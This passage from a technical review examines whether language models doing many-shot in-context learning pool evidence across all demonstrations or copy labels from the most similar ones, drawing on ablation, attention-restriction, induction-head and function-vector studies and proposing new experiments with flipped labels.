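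Another comparison in their results favours neighbours more clearly. The original Llama-2 model, which had room for about 100 demonstrations from BANKING77, reached 93.2% with neighbours that BM25 chose. A version of the model with a longer input limit reached only 88.1% with up to 1,750 random demonstrations.

Even this doesn't rule out pooling. The training data hold about 130 examples of each category, and a good search might put dozens from the correct category into a prompt of 100 examples, while a prompt of 1,750 randomly chosen examples would have about 23. A model that combined all the examples of a category would therefore also do better with the shorter prompt.

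Bertsch and colleagues also tested the easiest form of copying by including the test messages themselves among the demonstrations. With 200 or 250 demonstrations, their two long-input versions of Llama-2 gave the right label about 98% to 99% of the time, averaged over BANKING77 and CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. These models therefore almost always use an exact match when its label is ordinary. We can't tell from this result what they do when the closest example is only a loose paraphrase.

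### A few neighbours and a fixed remainder

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern in two much more capable models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used up to 200 demonstrations and measured similarity with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). On a version of TREC with 50 question types, accuracy with similar demonstrations hardly changed after the first 50, while accuracy with random ones kept rising, especially between 150 and 200. On their other datasets, which covered entailment, mathematics and the choice of software tools, random selection came close to similarity selection within 200 demonstrations.

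On TREC, performance barely improved as the similarity-based prompt grew from 50 to 200 demonstrations, with the new ones less and less similar to the query. A model that used them to refine a general rule for the task should have improved, unless it had already learned all it could from the first 50.

Golchin and colleagues then built mixed prompts, each with the 20 examples closest to the query and between 30 and 180 others that stayed the same for every query. The fixed part saves computation because the model can process it once and reuse the result. The mixed prompts consistently beat random selection and did at least as well as the best alternative, so replacing most of the similar examples with random ones reduced performance little or not at all. The 20 closest examples probably account for most of the gain over random selection. Comparing prompts that contain only those 20 with prompts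 that add the fixed examples would measure what the fixed examples contribute.

There is also evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters when nobody selects neighbours. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* describes a method that picks one set of demonstrations for all queries. A small language model first trains a short numerical prefix on the whole training set, to stand in for the demonstrations. For each training example, the method records the gradient, which describes how that example would change the prefix, at several stages of training. It then looks for n demonstrations D that minimise

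‖G(all) − G(D)‖,

where G is the average gradient over a set of examples. The chosen set should therefore push the prefix in about the same direction as the full training data would.

Across nine datasets and prompts of 4 to 128 demonstrations, these sets beat random ones by about 4% on two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and by about 2% on five models that the study classes as closed-source. The gain can't come from matching demonstrations to each query, since every query gets the same ones. It is consistent with the model learning something from the set as a whole, but a more representative set probably also covers the possible inputs more evenly, so the average query would have a more similar demonstration in the prompt.

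### Removing the closest tenth

Zou and colleagues removed demonstrations instead of adding them. For each query they made two versions of the prompt, one without the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it and one without the 10% least similar, again according to BM25. They did this at seven prompt lengths, doubling from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and averaged the results into a "sample learning ratio":

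SLR = (1/7) Σ (score without the least similar 10%) / (score without the most similar 10%).

If a model relies on the examples most similar to the query, removing them should hurt more than removing distant ones, so the ratio of the first effect to the second should be above 1. If similarity to the query makes no difference, the ratio should be near 1.

The ratio was high for all the classification tasks in this comparison, though lower for one in which the model identifies how people in a dialogue are related. It was also high for a task in which the model names a geometric shape from the code that draws it, which amounts to classification. The ratio was close to 1 for mathematics problems, news summaries and most of the reasoning tasks.

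A high ratio could have a trivial cause. A 64,000-token BANKING77 prompt holds about 2,700 demonstrations, or roughly 35 for each of the 77 labels. Removing the 270 most similar ones could easily delete every example with the right label, which would leave little useful information for either copying or pooling.

Zou and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced each of the most similar demonstrations with a very dissimilar one that had the same label, then divided the original score by the new one. They tested LLaMA-3.1 and Qwen2 models on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Scores still fell more on classification tasks than on the others, but less than when they removed the demonstrations. The same pattern appeared when they measured similarity by meaning instead of shared words. The original effect is therefore probably due partly to missing labels and partly to similarity.

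They also tried the reverse, keeping only the closest 10% of the demonstrations. On BANKING77 and CLINC150, Qwen2-72B and LLaMA-3.1-70B did nearly as well with these as with the full prompt, and at 64,000 tokens the difference disappeared. This is the strongest result in this group against the idea that many-shot classification needs evidence from the whole prompt.

A tenth of such a prompt is still about 270 demonstrations for BANKING77 and 360 for CLINC150. A model could combine evidence from all of them, so the result doesn't show that the models used only a few neighbours.

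The tasks also limit what we can conclude. With 77 labels, most demonstrations are irrelevant to any particular query. A message about a lost card is of very little help in labelling a question on exchange rates, even to a learner that uses every example as efficiently as possible. But when two sentiment labels are flipped, every review in the prompt is evidence of the swap. A model might rely on the demonstrations most similar to the query in the first case and pool all of them in the second.

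### Tasks with a ratio near one

Zou and colleagues classify most tasks with a low ratio as "all-sample learning". But the ratio will also be near 1 if the demonstrations hardly matter. If a model can already solve a problem, removing either the closest 10% or the most distant 10% of demonstrations will leave its score unchanged.

Their own scores suggest that this happens often. The table shows the two large models' average scores on each of the two task groups that Zou and colleagues defined.

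| Model and group of tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, similar-sample tasks | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, all-sample tasks | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2-72B, similar-sample tasks | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-72B, all-sample tasks | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |

Longer prompts roughly doubled the scores on the similar-sample tasks but added only about 3 points at best on the all-sample tasks. Most of that smaller gain was gone by 64,000 tokens.

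When extra demonstrations improve the score only slightly, the ratio can't rise far above 1. If LLaMA-3.1-70B's whole improvement on the all-sample tasks came from close neighbours, and removing them took its score from 56.4 back to 53.3, the ratio would be 56.4 / 53.3, or about 1.06. On a chart where classification tasks are far above 1, that would look like no retrieval. The same calculation for the similar-sample tasks, using the score at 64,000 tokens, gives a ratio of about 2. These are averages, so single tasks could behave differently, but the ratio clearly can't detect much copying where extra demonstrations bring little benefit.

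Zou and colleagues checked for this problem with another experiment on LLaMA-3.1-70B. They started from the demonstrations that fit in 1,000 tokens and lengthened the prompt either by adding new demonstrations or by repeating the original ones. If new demonstrations teach the model something, they should help more than repeats. On two sets of school science questions, a set of graduate-level science questions and a word-sorting task, repeats worked just as well. Zou and colleagues concluded that these tasks don't benefit from more demonstrations, and dropped two of them from a stricter list of all-sample tasks.

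New demonstrations helped more than repeated ones on the mathematics problems, the summaries, bracket matching, spotting translation errors, and, when the demonstrations included worked explanations, the graduate-level questions. These tasks are better candidates for pooling, since the benefit doesn't seem to depend on similarity to the query. It is less clear what the model learns from the new demonstrations. It may pick up a style of working or the right length for a summary, which is very different from inferring a new mapping between inputs and labels.

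Even when demonstrations matter, removing 10% of them can leave many close neighbours in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain 500 film reviews, half of them hostile, all with flipped labels, and the query might be another hostile review. If the model measures similarity by sentiment, the query has 250 close neighbours. Removing the nearest 50 leaves 200 that support the same answer, so a model that copied from neighbours could still have a ratio very close to 1.

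### Reordering and grouping

The order of the demonstrations can't affect a similarity vote or a least-squares fit, so if reordering them changes the answers, neither of these simple models fully describes the language model's behavior.

When Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations in their prompts, the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10, on every dataset. Pooling would explain this if the effects of individual positions average out over a long prompt. Copying from similar demonstrations would also explain it. With 10 demonstrations and dozens of possible labels, most queries have no similar demonstration to copy from, so the model's predictions have low confidence and reordering can change them. With 1,000, there is usually a close match, and the prediction is confident.

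Sorting the demonstrations by label reduced accuracy much more. On CLINC150, which has 151 labels, it lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token version of Llama-2 by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations. The same model scored 84.4% with that many in random order, so sorting would have left it at about 59%. Sorting had little effect on short prompts, as expected, because a prompt with 10 demonstrations and 151 possible labels seldom contains the same label twice.

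The simplest copying account does not easily explain this result, because every query still had the same neighbours with the same labels in its prompt, yet the model often failed to use them. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a demonstration becomes more useful when the model reads it near demonstrations with different labels, and that this contextualisation works only over short distances. In a sorted prompt, nearby demonstrations nearly all have the same label. Their experiments restricting attention between demonstrations test this idea more directly.

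The position of the labels is another possible explanation. Kossen and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that models tend to predict labels that appear often near the end of the prompt. The end of a sorted prompt contains only a few of the 151 labels, rather than the mixture found in a randomly ordered one, so a model with this tendency would choose those few too often. The loss of 25.7 points could come from either cause, or from both.

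### Changing the mapping halfway

Reordering consistent examples is a mild test, because every demonstration supports the same mapping wherever it stands. Kossen and colleagues ran a harsher one, in which the prompt contradicts itself. They compared three kinds of prompt:

- N demonstrations with ordinary labels, followed by N with flipped labels;
- N with flipped labels, followed by N with ordinary ones;
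- ordinary and flipped labels in alternation.

After 2N demonstrations, each prompt contains the same number of examples of both mappings, so a learner that weighted every example equally would make the same predictions in all three cases. But for almost all combinations of model and task, the predictions differed significantly between the cases and favoured whichever mapping came last. They began to shift as soon as the mapping changed.

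If these models pool evidence, they don't weight it equally. In a simple version of unequal pooling, each demonstration might have 2% less weight than the one after it. With N at 20, the older block would have about two thirds of the weight of the newer one. The model would usually follow the newer mapping, though the older examples would still count as evidence against it.

Copying can also explain the result. Suppose the query has two equally close neighbours, one marked "positive" near the start of the prompt and one marked "negative" near the end. A model that copied the later label would follow the recent mapping without combining demonstrations. Comparing the model's predictions on these prompts with its predictions on prompts that contain only the last N demonstrations would help. If the predictions were the same, the older block would have had no influence.

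Equal weighting is ideal only if the rule never changes, although Kossen and colleagues treat it as a property of an ideal learner. A learner that allowed for a change partway through should trust recent examples more, and would have been right to do so in this experiment. The preference for recent labels may therefore be a reasonable habit that a model learns from text, where the subject often changes. It would lower accuracy only in prompts where the order of the examples doesn't matter.

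### Combining separate predictions

Instead of asking whether a model pools its demonstrations, an experimenter can do the pooling. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-Context Learning*, divided the demonstrations into b groups and gave the model a separate prompt for each group, with the same query at the end. Group i yields a probability pᵢ(y) for each label y. They combined these probabilities in three ways, using weights wᵢ that sum to one:

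- a weighted average, Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y);
- a weighted product, Π pᵢ(y)^wᵢ;
- a maximum, which takes the largest value of wᵢ pᵢ(y) over all the groups.

The weights were either equal or based on how similar each group's inputs were to the query. No demonstration can affect how the model processes a demonstration in another group, so the method excludes contextualisation between groups. With one demonstration per group, the weighted average closely resembles the similarity vote described earlier, except that each vote is a full prediction by the model rather than a copied label.

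Khalifa and colleagues tried this on 12 datasets with GPT-J, using 6 or 10 demonstrations. The maximum with similarity weights did best, beating an ordinary prompt with all the demonstrations by 2.4 points with 6 demonstrations and by 1.9 with 10. Part of that advantage came from the similarity information. When they added this information to the ordinary prompt by placing the most similar demonstrations last, the lead shrank to 1.2 points with 6 demonstrations and 0.75 with 10.

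So on these familiar tasks, GPT-J gained little or nothing from reading the demonstrations together. The best-performing method, taking the maximum, also pools the least of the three. Its final answer is the label with the highest weighted probability from any one group, so another group can change the answer only by giving a different label a higher weighted probability.

None of these methods can accumulate evidence in the way a flip seems to require. Suppose five groups of flipped demonstrations each lead the model to give the flipped answer a probability of 70%. With equal weights, the average, the product and the maximum all give 70%. If the five groups were independent evidence and the model had no prior preference, adding their log-odds would give odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, in favour of the flip, a probability of 98.6%.

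In Krishna Kumar's study, the base version of LLaMA-3.1 8B gave the flipped answer on 22% of film-review sentences after one flipped demonstration and on 63% after eight. If a single demonstration usually fails to change the answer, averaging eight separate predictions will usually fail too, because the pretraining preference affects all of them. The model therefore seems to get more from eight demonstrations in one prompt than such an average could provide. It might be adding up evidence, or one of the eight might be similar enough to the test sentence to change the answer by itself.

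Running the ensemble on flipped labels would help to show whether the model pools the whole prompt or relies on one close neighbour. If one close neighbour is enough, the group that contains it should give the flipped answer by itself, and the maximum with similarity weights should often select that group. If the model has to add up evidence, the full prompt should do much better than every ensemble of small groups. The gap should be widest for a new rule that no small group can reveal, such as the parity of a hidden subset of bits.

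### Removing neighbours under flipped labels or a new mapping

The experiments by Bertsch, Zou, Golchin, Khalifa and their colleagues all kept the ordinary labels, as did those on gradient matching. Kossen and colleagues flipped labels within a prompt but didn't remove the query's neighbours. Doing both in one experiment would be a much more direct test of whether a model pools the whole prompt.

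A basic version would use several hundred film reviews with flipped labels. For each query, the experimenter would remove the closest 10 reviews, then 50, then 100, and record the probability of the flipped answer after each removal. The random removals used for comparison would have to take out the same number of reviews with each label, because a hostile review's closest neighbours are mostly hostile reviews labelled "positive", and removing them makes "positive" rarer in the prompt.

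With only two labels, though, the experiment can't usefully remove every hostile review, because "negative" would then be the only label left and a model could simply repeat it.

A task with four labels could distinguish copying from inferring the missing pair. In the rotation of news topics that Kossen and colleagues used, science articles are labeled "world". The prompt could name all four permitted labels but include no science articles, with a science article as the query. A model that copies could answer only "sports", "business" or "science and technology", because no demonstration is labeled "world". Pretraining also favors "science and technology". The answer "world" would therefore be evidence that the model had inferred the other three pairs and matched each topic to a different label.

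Such an answer would show that the model had combined demonstrations unlike the query, but not that it had combined hundreds, because one clean example of each remaining topic is enough. Mislabelling some of the demonstrations at random would raise the number needed, since the model would need many examples of each topic to be sure of its label. Failure would be harder to interpret, because even LLaMA-2 70B had great trouble with the full rotation with 45 demonstrations in the prompt.

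Parity, a new mapping, offers an even sharper contrast. In the earlier example with eight-bit strings, copying the label of the closest demonstration is right only about 2% of the time. If the experimenter removes every string that differs from the query by one bit, the closest remaining string almost always differs by two bits and so has the right label. Copying would then be right nearly 100% of the time, while a model that had found the rule would score 100% both times and one that guessed would stay at 50%.

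## Restricting attention and tracing the circuits

A transformer can combine evidence from different demonstrations in two places. Demonstrations can take in information from one another (contextualisation), and the query position can combine information from many demonstrations (aggregation). Removing or reordering demonstrations affects both processes at once, so to separate them researchers have to intervene in the network itself, by blocking some of its attention or swapping the information that the attention carries.

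### Block attention

Bertsch and colleagues restricted contextualisation and left aggregation alone. They divided the demonstrations in a long prompt into blocks of b, and let each demonstration attend only to

- the demonstrations before it in its own block;
- the two blocks just before its own;
- the first block in the prompt.

The query could still attend to every demonstration. The first block is on the list because language models tend to attend heavily to the start of a text, whatever it contains, and block attention did not work well without it.

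In one experiment, Bertsch and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed and varied the block size. On BANKING77, the 32,000-token version of Llama-2 reached 95% of its accuracy with ordinary attention when each block held 50 demonstrations. The model scores 82.4% on its longest prompts of random demonstrations, and 95% of that would be about 78%. With blocks of fewer than 10, accuracy was close to zero. The other datasets also needed blocks of roughly 50 to reach 95%.

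In another experiment, Bertsch and colleagues fixed the block size and added more blocks. When blocks held fewer than about 10 demonstrations, using many blocks gave lower accuracy than using one. Above that size, adding blocks raised accuracy sharply. They take this to support their view that long prompts help mainly through retrieval, rather than because the model relates the demonstrations to one another and so learns a better boundary between the categories.

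### Why pooling survives the restriction

The results support half of this conclusion, since distant demonstrations apparently don't need to attend to each other directly. But the experiment isn't evidence for retrieval over pooling, because the query can still attend to every demonstration. Block attention would still let the query position average a thousand labels or add up a little evidence from each demonstration.

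Adding random demonstrations makes the query's category more likely to appear in the prompt. That would help any learner, so the gain from extra blocks doesn't favour retrieval either.

A demonstration can also attend to more demonstrations than the block size suggests. With b demonstrations per block, the last one in a block can attend to b − 1 others in its own block, 2b in the two blocks before it and b in the first block, for a total of 4b − 1. With blocks of 50, that is 199 demonstrations, more than the prompts in most of the flipped-label experiments contained.

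Information can travel further over several layers, because the restriction applies separately in each one. In one layer, a demonstration can take in information from two blocks back, and in the next layer it can pass that information to a demonstration two blocks ahead. A 32,000-token prompt holds about 1,170 demonstrations from BANKING77, or 24 blocks of 50. Information from the second block could therefore reach the last in 11 layers, and this version of Llama-2 has 32. With blocks of five, it would take 116 layers. How much information is preserved from layer to layer is unknown, but blocks of 50 don't prevent it from reaching the last block.

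Lack of context can't fully explain why small blocks fail. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that demonstrations with too little context become less informative, but the model does better with a single block of five, where a demonstration can attend to at most four others, than with many small blocks in which a demonstration can attend to up to 19. Perhaps the model performs badly when hundreds of demonstrations all have internal representations like those found near the start of a prompt, since it was never trained on such input.

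These experiments also used ordinary labels. If the labels were flipped, a block of 50 reviews would contain plenty of evidence of the flip, so a model might be able to infer it without attention between distant blocks.

### Copying with induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known mechanism by which the query could retrieve earlier examples. An induction head is an attention head that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads are essential to in-context learning.

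The rule takes two layers. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of B also holds information about A. In the later layer, the induction head at the newest A attends to positions that hold this information, including B's, and makes B more likely as the next token.

A query seldom repeats a film review from the prompt word for word, so exact matching rarely helps. A circuit that matched inputs with similar meanings and copied the labels that follow them would work as the nearest-neighbour account describes.

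Copying can't explain everything models do with demonstrations. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, then asks about Japan. "Tokyo" is nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to infer from the demonstrations that the task is to name capitals, then supply the answer from its knowledge.

Most of the circuit studies use tasks like naming capitals. In a sentiment task, by contrast, the prompt contains both possible answers, and copying one of them can work. The studies' findings may therefore not apply to flipped labels, where a model can copy an answer from the prompt.

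### Tracing the path from demonstrations to answer

Bakalova and colleagues traced how information flows through Gemma-2 2B on five tasks: naming capitals, forming the past tense, capitalising words, matching athletes to sports, and copying a word. The prompts held 3 or 10 demonstrations. They switched off a connection between two positions by replacing the information passing along it with information from a prompt of random words. If the model still answered correctly with most connections switched off, the remaining ones were enough for the task.

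The simplest circuit tested had no contextualisation. Each input could send information to its own output, and the outputs and the query could send information to the final position, where the model answers. This circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation. Adding connections between demonstrations raised the share to at least 90% on all five tasks with 10 demonstrations. The same circuits also reached 90% in the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

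The extra connections were mostly short. In every task except capitalisation, each demonstration needed information from at most the one immediately before it. This agrees well with the block-attention results, where nearby demonstrations were also enough.

Bakalova and colleagues then found that the connections between demonstrations mostly conveyed what kinds of inputs and outputs the task has, such as countries and cities. The connections from the outputs to the final position conveyed how the inputs relate to the outputs. When the researchers swapped in information from mismatched pairs, such as France with London, the model failed on four tasks. The exception was matching athletes with sports, where the model kept more than 90% of its full accuracy. Random labels would do little harm on such a task, which may explain part of what Min and colleagues observed.

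Bakalova and colleagues also tested directly whether the model searches for demonstrations similar to the query. Attention weights depend on how well a vector at the final position matches a vector at each demonstration, so they replaced one or the other with vectors from different prompts for the same task. If the model relied on such a search, this should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy barely changed on any task.

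The model's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on a similarity search in these tasks. The model might still perform one, but every country-capital pair identifies the task equally well, so the answer doesn't depend on which pair gets the most attention. With arbitrary or flipped labels, a model that copies labels from demonstrations would often copy the wrong label if it attended to the wrong demonstration, so the same swap would be a more sensitive test in those tasks.

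### When demonstrations are ambiguous

Contextualisation matters more when some demonstrations fit two tasks. The past tense of "put" is "put", so that pair fits both the past-tense task and the copying task, whereas "make" and "made" fit only the past-tense task. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts in which 7 of the 10 demonstrations were ambiguous in this way. The full model was right 95% of the time on these prompts. Without contextualisation, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts. Most of its errors came from copying the verb.

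They considered two explanations. Information that the task is the past tense might pass from the unambiguous demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, or the ambiguous demonstrations might change how the model represents the unambiguous ones. To decide between these, they replaced the internal representations of the unambiguous demonstrations with ones from prompts that had no ambiguous verbs. Accuracy fell drastically, even though the replacements came from valid past-tense examples. The same kind of replacement for the ambiguous demonstrations had little effect.

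So the three informative demonstrations outweigh the other seven only because those seven affect their representations. This is good evidence that a prediction can depend on a combination of demonstrations. It doesn't show that the model needs many of them, since a single pair such as "make" and "made" rules out copying.

### Adding up function vectors

A function vector is an internal activation that carries the task and can make the model perform it on a prompt without demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each demonstration contributes to it:

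1. They scrambled the labels in a prompt, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effect are the function-vector heads.
2. For an intact prompt, they added up the outputs of these heads at the final position. The sum v is that prompt's function vector.
3. They blocked the final position's attention to every demonstration except the i-th and calculated the vector again, which gave that demonstration's contribution vᵢ.
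4. They fitted v ≈ Σ wᵢvᵢ, with the same weights wᵢ for a whole batch of prompts.
5. They added the reconstructed vector to the model's internal state on prompts without demonstrations, and counted the correct answers.

The weighted sum closely matched the real vectors. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and R², the share of variation the fit explains, was at least 0.875. The reconstructed vector also produced most of the correct answers that the real one did. The model could not have copied these answers from a neighbouring demonstration, because the prompt contained none.

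The fit looks less impressive because Wang and colleagues often still got a cosine between 0.80 and 0.85 and an R² between 0.70 and 0.80 when they built the sum from other prompts' contributions. Much of each contribution must therefore be the same across all prompts for a given task. Any country paired with its capital seems to push the vector in roughly the same direction, so although the model does combine its demonstrations, one might have been enough.

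### Where the attention goes

Wang and colleagues measured how evenly the function-vector heads spread their attention with the normalised entropy

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n,

where pᵢ is the share of attention on the i-th of n demonstrations. It equals 1 when the shares are equal. On ordinary tasks it was above 0.95, and with 10 demonstrations it was about 0.99. At 0.99, one demonstration could have 17% of the attention if the other nine shared the rest equally. A head that put 90% on one demonstration would score about 0.24.

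Averaging can make attention look more even than it is. The demonstration most similar to the query is in a different position in each prompt, so if the shares pᵢ are averages over many prompts, they could be nearly equal even when the head attends mostly to that demonstration every time. Calculating entropy separately for each prompt and head would avoid this problem. The swap test by Bakalova and colleagues doesn't rely on such averages, but for the reason given above, it can't show where the attention goes either.

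When some demonstrations were ambiguous, the attention became uneven. In past-tense prompts with three informative demonstrations out of ten, those three received 32% of the attention without contextualisation, close to an equal share, and 61% with it. The fitted weights changed in the same way. These are the weights for five demonstrations in the ambiguous past-tense task:

| Demonstration | Fits | Weight without contextualisation | Weight with contextualisation |
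|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | past tense and copying | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | past tense only | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 | past tense and copying | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | past tense only | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | past tense and copying | 0.35 | −0.01 |

Without contextualisation, the last demonstrations had the most weight, whatever they contained. With it, the two informative ones dominated.

To find out what guides this choice, Wang and colleagues recalculated the signal that directs the final position's attention, using prompts with either unrelated demonstrations or a different query. On most ambiguous tasks, a different query mainly changed the total attention the demonstrations received, while unrelated demonstrations changed which ones received it. The exception was capitalisation, where the query mattered more. In most cases, then, the model favoured demonstrations that identified the task, whether or not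 they resembled the query.

Contextualisation helped mostly by redirecting attention. On ambiguous tasks, redirected attention raised the accuracy of the injected vector by at least 5 points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design, while changes in the information carried did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither had an effect of that size in 48 of 90 combinations.

This is the clearest evidence from pretrained language models of pooling that doesn't rely on similarity to the query. But nearly all the prompts had only 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tried 20, still far fewer than 500, on two tasks with two Gemma-2 models. The fit was weaker in places, with cosines from 0.85 to 0.97 and R² from 0.69 to 0.90. The lowest R² is about the same as for the mismatched contributions in shorter prompts.

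### The limits of a single vector

Gemma-2 could already name capitals and form past tenses, so the vector only had to specify which function to apply. For a new mapping, the vector may have to carry more information than that.

How much information a vector would have to carry depends on the mapping. A model that can already recognise sentiment needs only one extra instruction, to swap the two labels, and a vector could easily carry that. At the other extreme, suppose the prompt pairs 100 words with 100 other words at random. There are 100! possible pairings, so specifying one takes about 525 bits. The vectors in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 entries and could in principle hold that much. But the later layers would also have to turn the vector back into the full table of pairs, and little in ordinary text would train a model to do that.

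The model doesn't need such a vector anyway, because it can leave the table in the prompt and look up each pair when a query requires it, as an induction head does. Pooling would be useless, because none of the random pairs gives information about the others.

A sum of contributions works better when the rule comes from a known family. A vector could have one entry for each candidate rule, and each demonstration would add to that entry the logarithm of the probability that the rule gives to the demonstration's label. The totals are exactly what an ideal learner needs to compare the rules. Parity over a hidden subset of 8 bits has 256 candidates, which would fit in a vector of 2,304 entries. With 12 bits there are 4,096 candidates, too many for one entry each. The network could pack them more tightly, but it would still need layers that can apply whichever rule scores highest.

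### Two circuits in small transformers

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found this kind of limit in small two-layer networks. Gibson and colleagues trained the networks on sequences from Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had 10 states, and the network had to predict the next state. They varied K, the number of different chains in the training data.

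With few training chains, the network learned to recognise them. It spread its attention widely over the sequence, combined the information into a vector that identified the chain, and used this to recall the chain's probabilities from its weights. With many chains, it instead developed an induction circuit that found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged over what had followed them. The induction circuit also worked on chains not seen in training, whereas a network that relied on recognising its training chains did not.

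At intermediate values of K, the induction circuit appeared early in training, and recognition later replaced it. Above a second threshold, the induction circuit was permanent. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a bottleneck in the network's representations, because at higher K the network could no longer encode and retrieve the chains reliably.

These networks pooled the whole sequence to identify a familiar rule, but they handled an unfamiliar rule by matching the current state to its earlier occurrences. This contradicts the usual interpretation of success on new mappings, which is that the model pools the whole prompt. If all states are equally common, the current state has occurred about 26 times in a sequence of 256, so the induction circuit averages over those 26 places and gives the rest hardly any weight. With demonstrations, the equivalent would be a vote among only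 the most similar examples.

This pattern doesn't always hold, since Gibson and colleagues show that with certain architectures, the pooling circuit can also handle unfamiliar chains. A language model has many more layers and heads than these networks, and it could contain both kinds of circuit and use them for different tasks. We therefore can't tell from a good score on a new mapping which circuit produced it.

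### Contexts that rearrange word meanings

Long contexts can also change how a model represents familiar words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1 8B the sequence of words visited on a random walk across the grid. The model had to predict a possible next word, meaning a neighbour of the last one.

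As the list grew, the model's internal representations of the words rearranged themselves to match the grid. Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the representation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. No single step of the walk reveals the grid, so this looks like the result of pooling the whole context.

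When the words were the days of the week, arranged on a ring in scrambled order, the normal weekly order remained the strongest pattern in the representations, and the new order appeared only in weaker patterns. The model's predictions still followed the new order, given enough context. Similarly, Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy on flipped labels recovered more fully than confidence.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so a model that repeats whatever followed the current word last time will always make a valid move. Switching off the induction heads, which do this kind of copying, substantially lowered performance. The same circuits could account for the grid-like representations. When a head adds information about the previous word to each position, it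 mixes the representations of neighbouring words, which would make them more alike.

Park and colleagues compared the model with two simple copiers, one that was always right if the current word had appeared at least once before and one that needed two earlier appearances. Neither matched the model's learning curve. But a copier that becomes more reliable gradually, over several appearances, wouldn't match the two simple copiers' curves either, so the mismatch doesn't rule out that kind of copying.

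In a stricter test, the model must produce a word that never directly follows the current one in the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave models a walk followed by a few pairs in which the second word lay two rows below the first. On the four-by-four grid, the models completed a new pair correctly about 40% of the time. Choosing at random among the words two steps away would give 25%, so the models used some information about direction, but not very well. Most other layouts and rules were harder.

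The models could often infer the rule. When the prompt stated each word's position, some exceeded 75% on the same grid. Their internal representations of the walk also contained the grid. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, because the model has formed it but doesn't use it for the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adapts the task to pairs that lie two steps to the right and gives a more favourable account of what demonstrations can achieve. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, a detectable pattern inside a model is weak evidence that the model's answers depend on it.

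### Flipped labels at hundreds of demonstrations

None of these experiments traces flipped labels or a new labelling rule through hundreds of demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues used at most 10 demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues at most 20. Bertsch and colleagues used far longer prompts, but with ordinary labels and no limit on what the query could attend to. Park and colleagues combined long contexts with an unfamiliar structure, but without labelled demonstrations.

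The existing methods could be adapted to a prompt of 500 flipped reviews. An experimenter could block the reviews from attending to one another, then let the query attend to all 500, to the ten most similar to it, or to ten random ones with the same balance of labels. If the model only takes a vote among the most similar reviews, it should do about as well with the ten most similar as with all 500, and worse with the random ten. If it pools evidence that the labels are flipped, it should do about equally well with either set of ten, and better with all 500.

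Injecting a function vector would test copying even more directly. The experimenter could extract the vector from the 500 flipped reviews and add it to prompts that contain only a new review. If the model then called hostile reviews "positive" and friendly ones "negative", it could not have copied the answers, because the prompts would contain no labeled examples. The test needs both kinds of review, since a vector that merely made "positive" more likely would also produce the flipped label for hostile reviews. Repeating the test with vectors from 1, 10 and 100 flipped reviews would show how many demonstrations are needed to produce a vector that swaps the labels.
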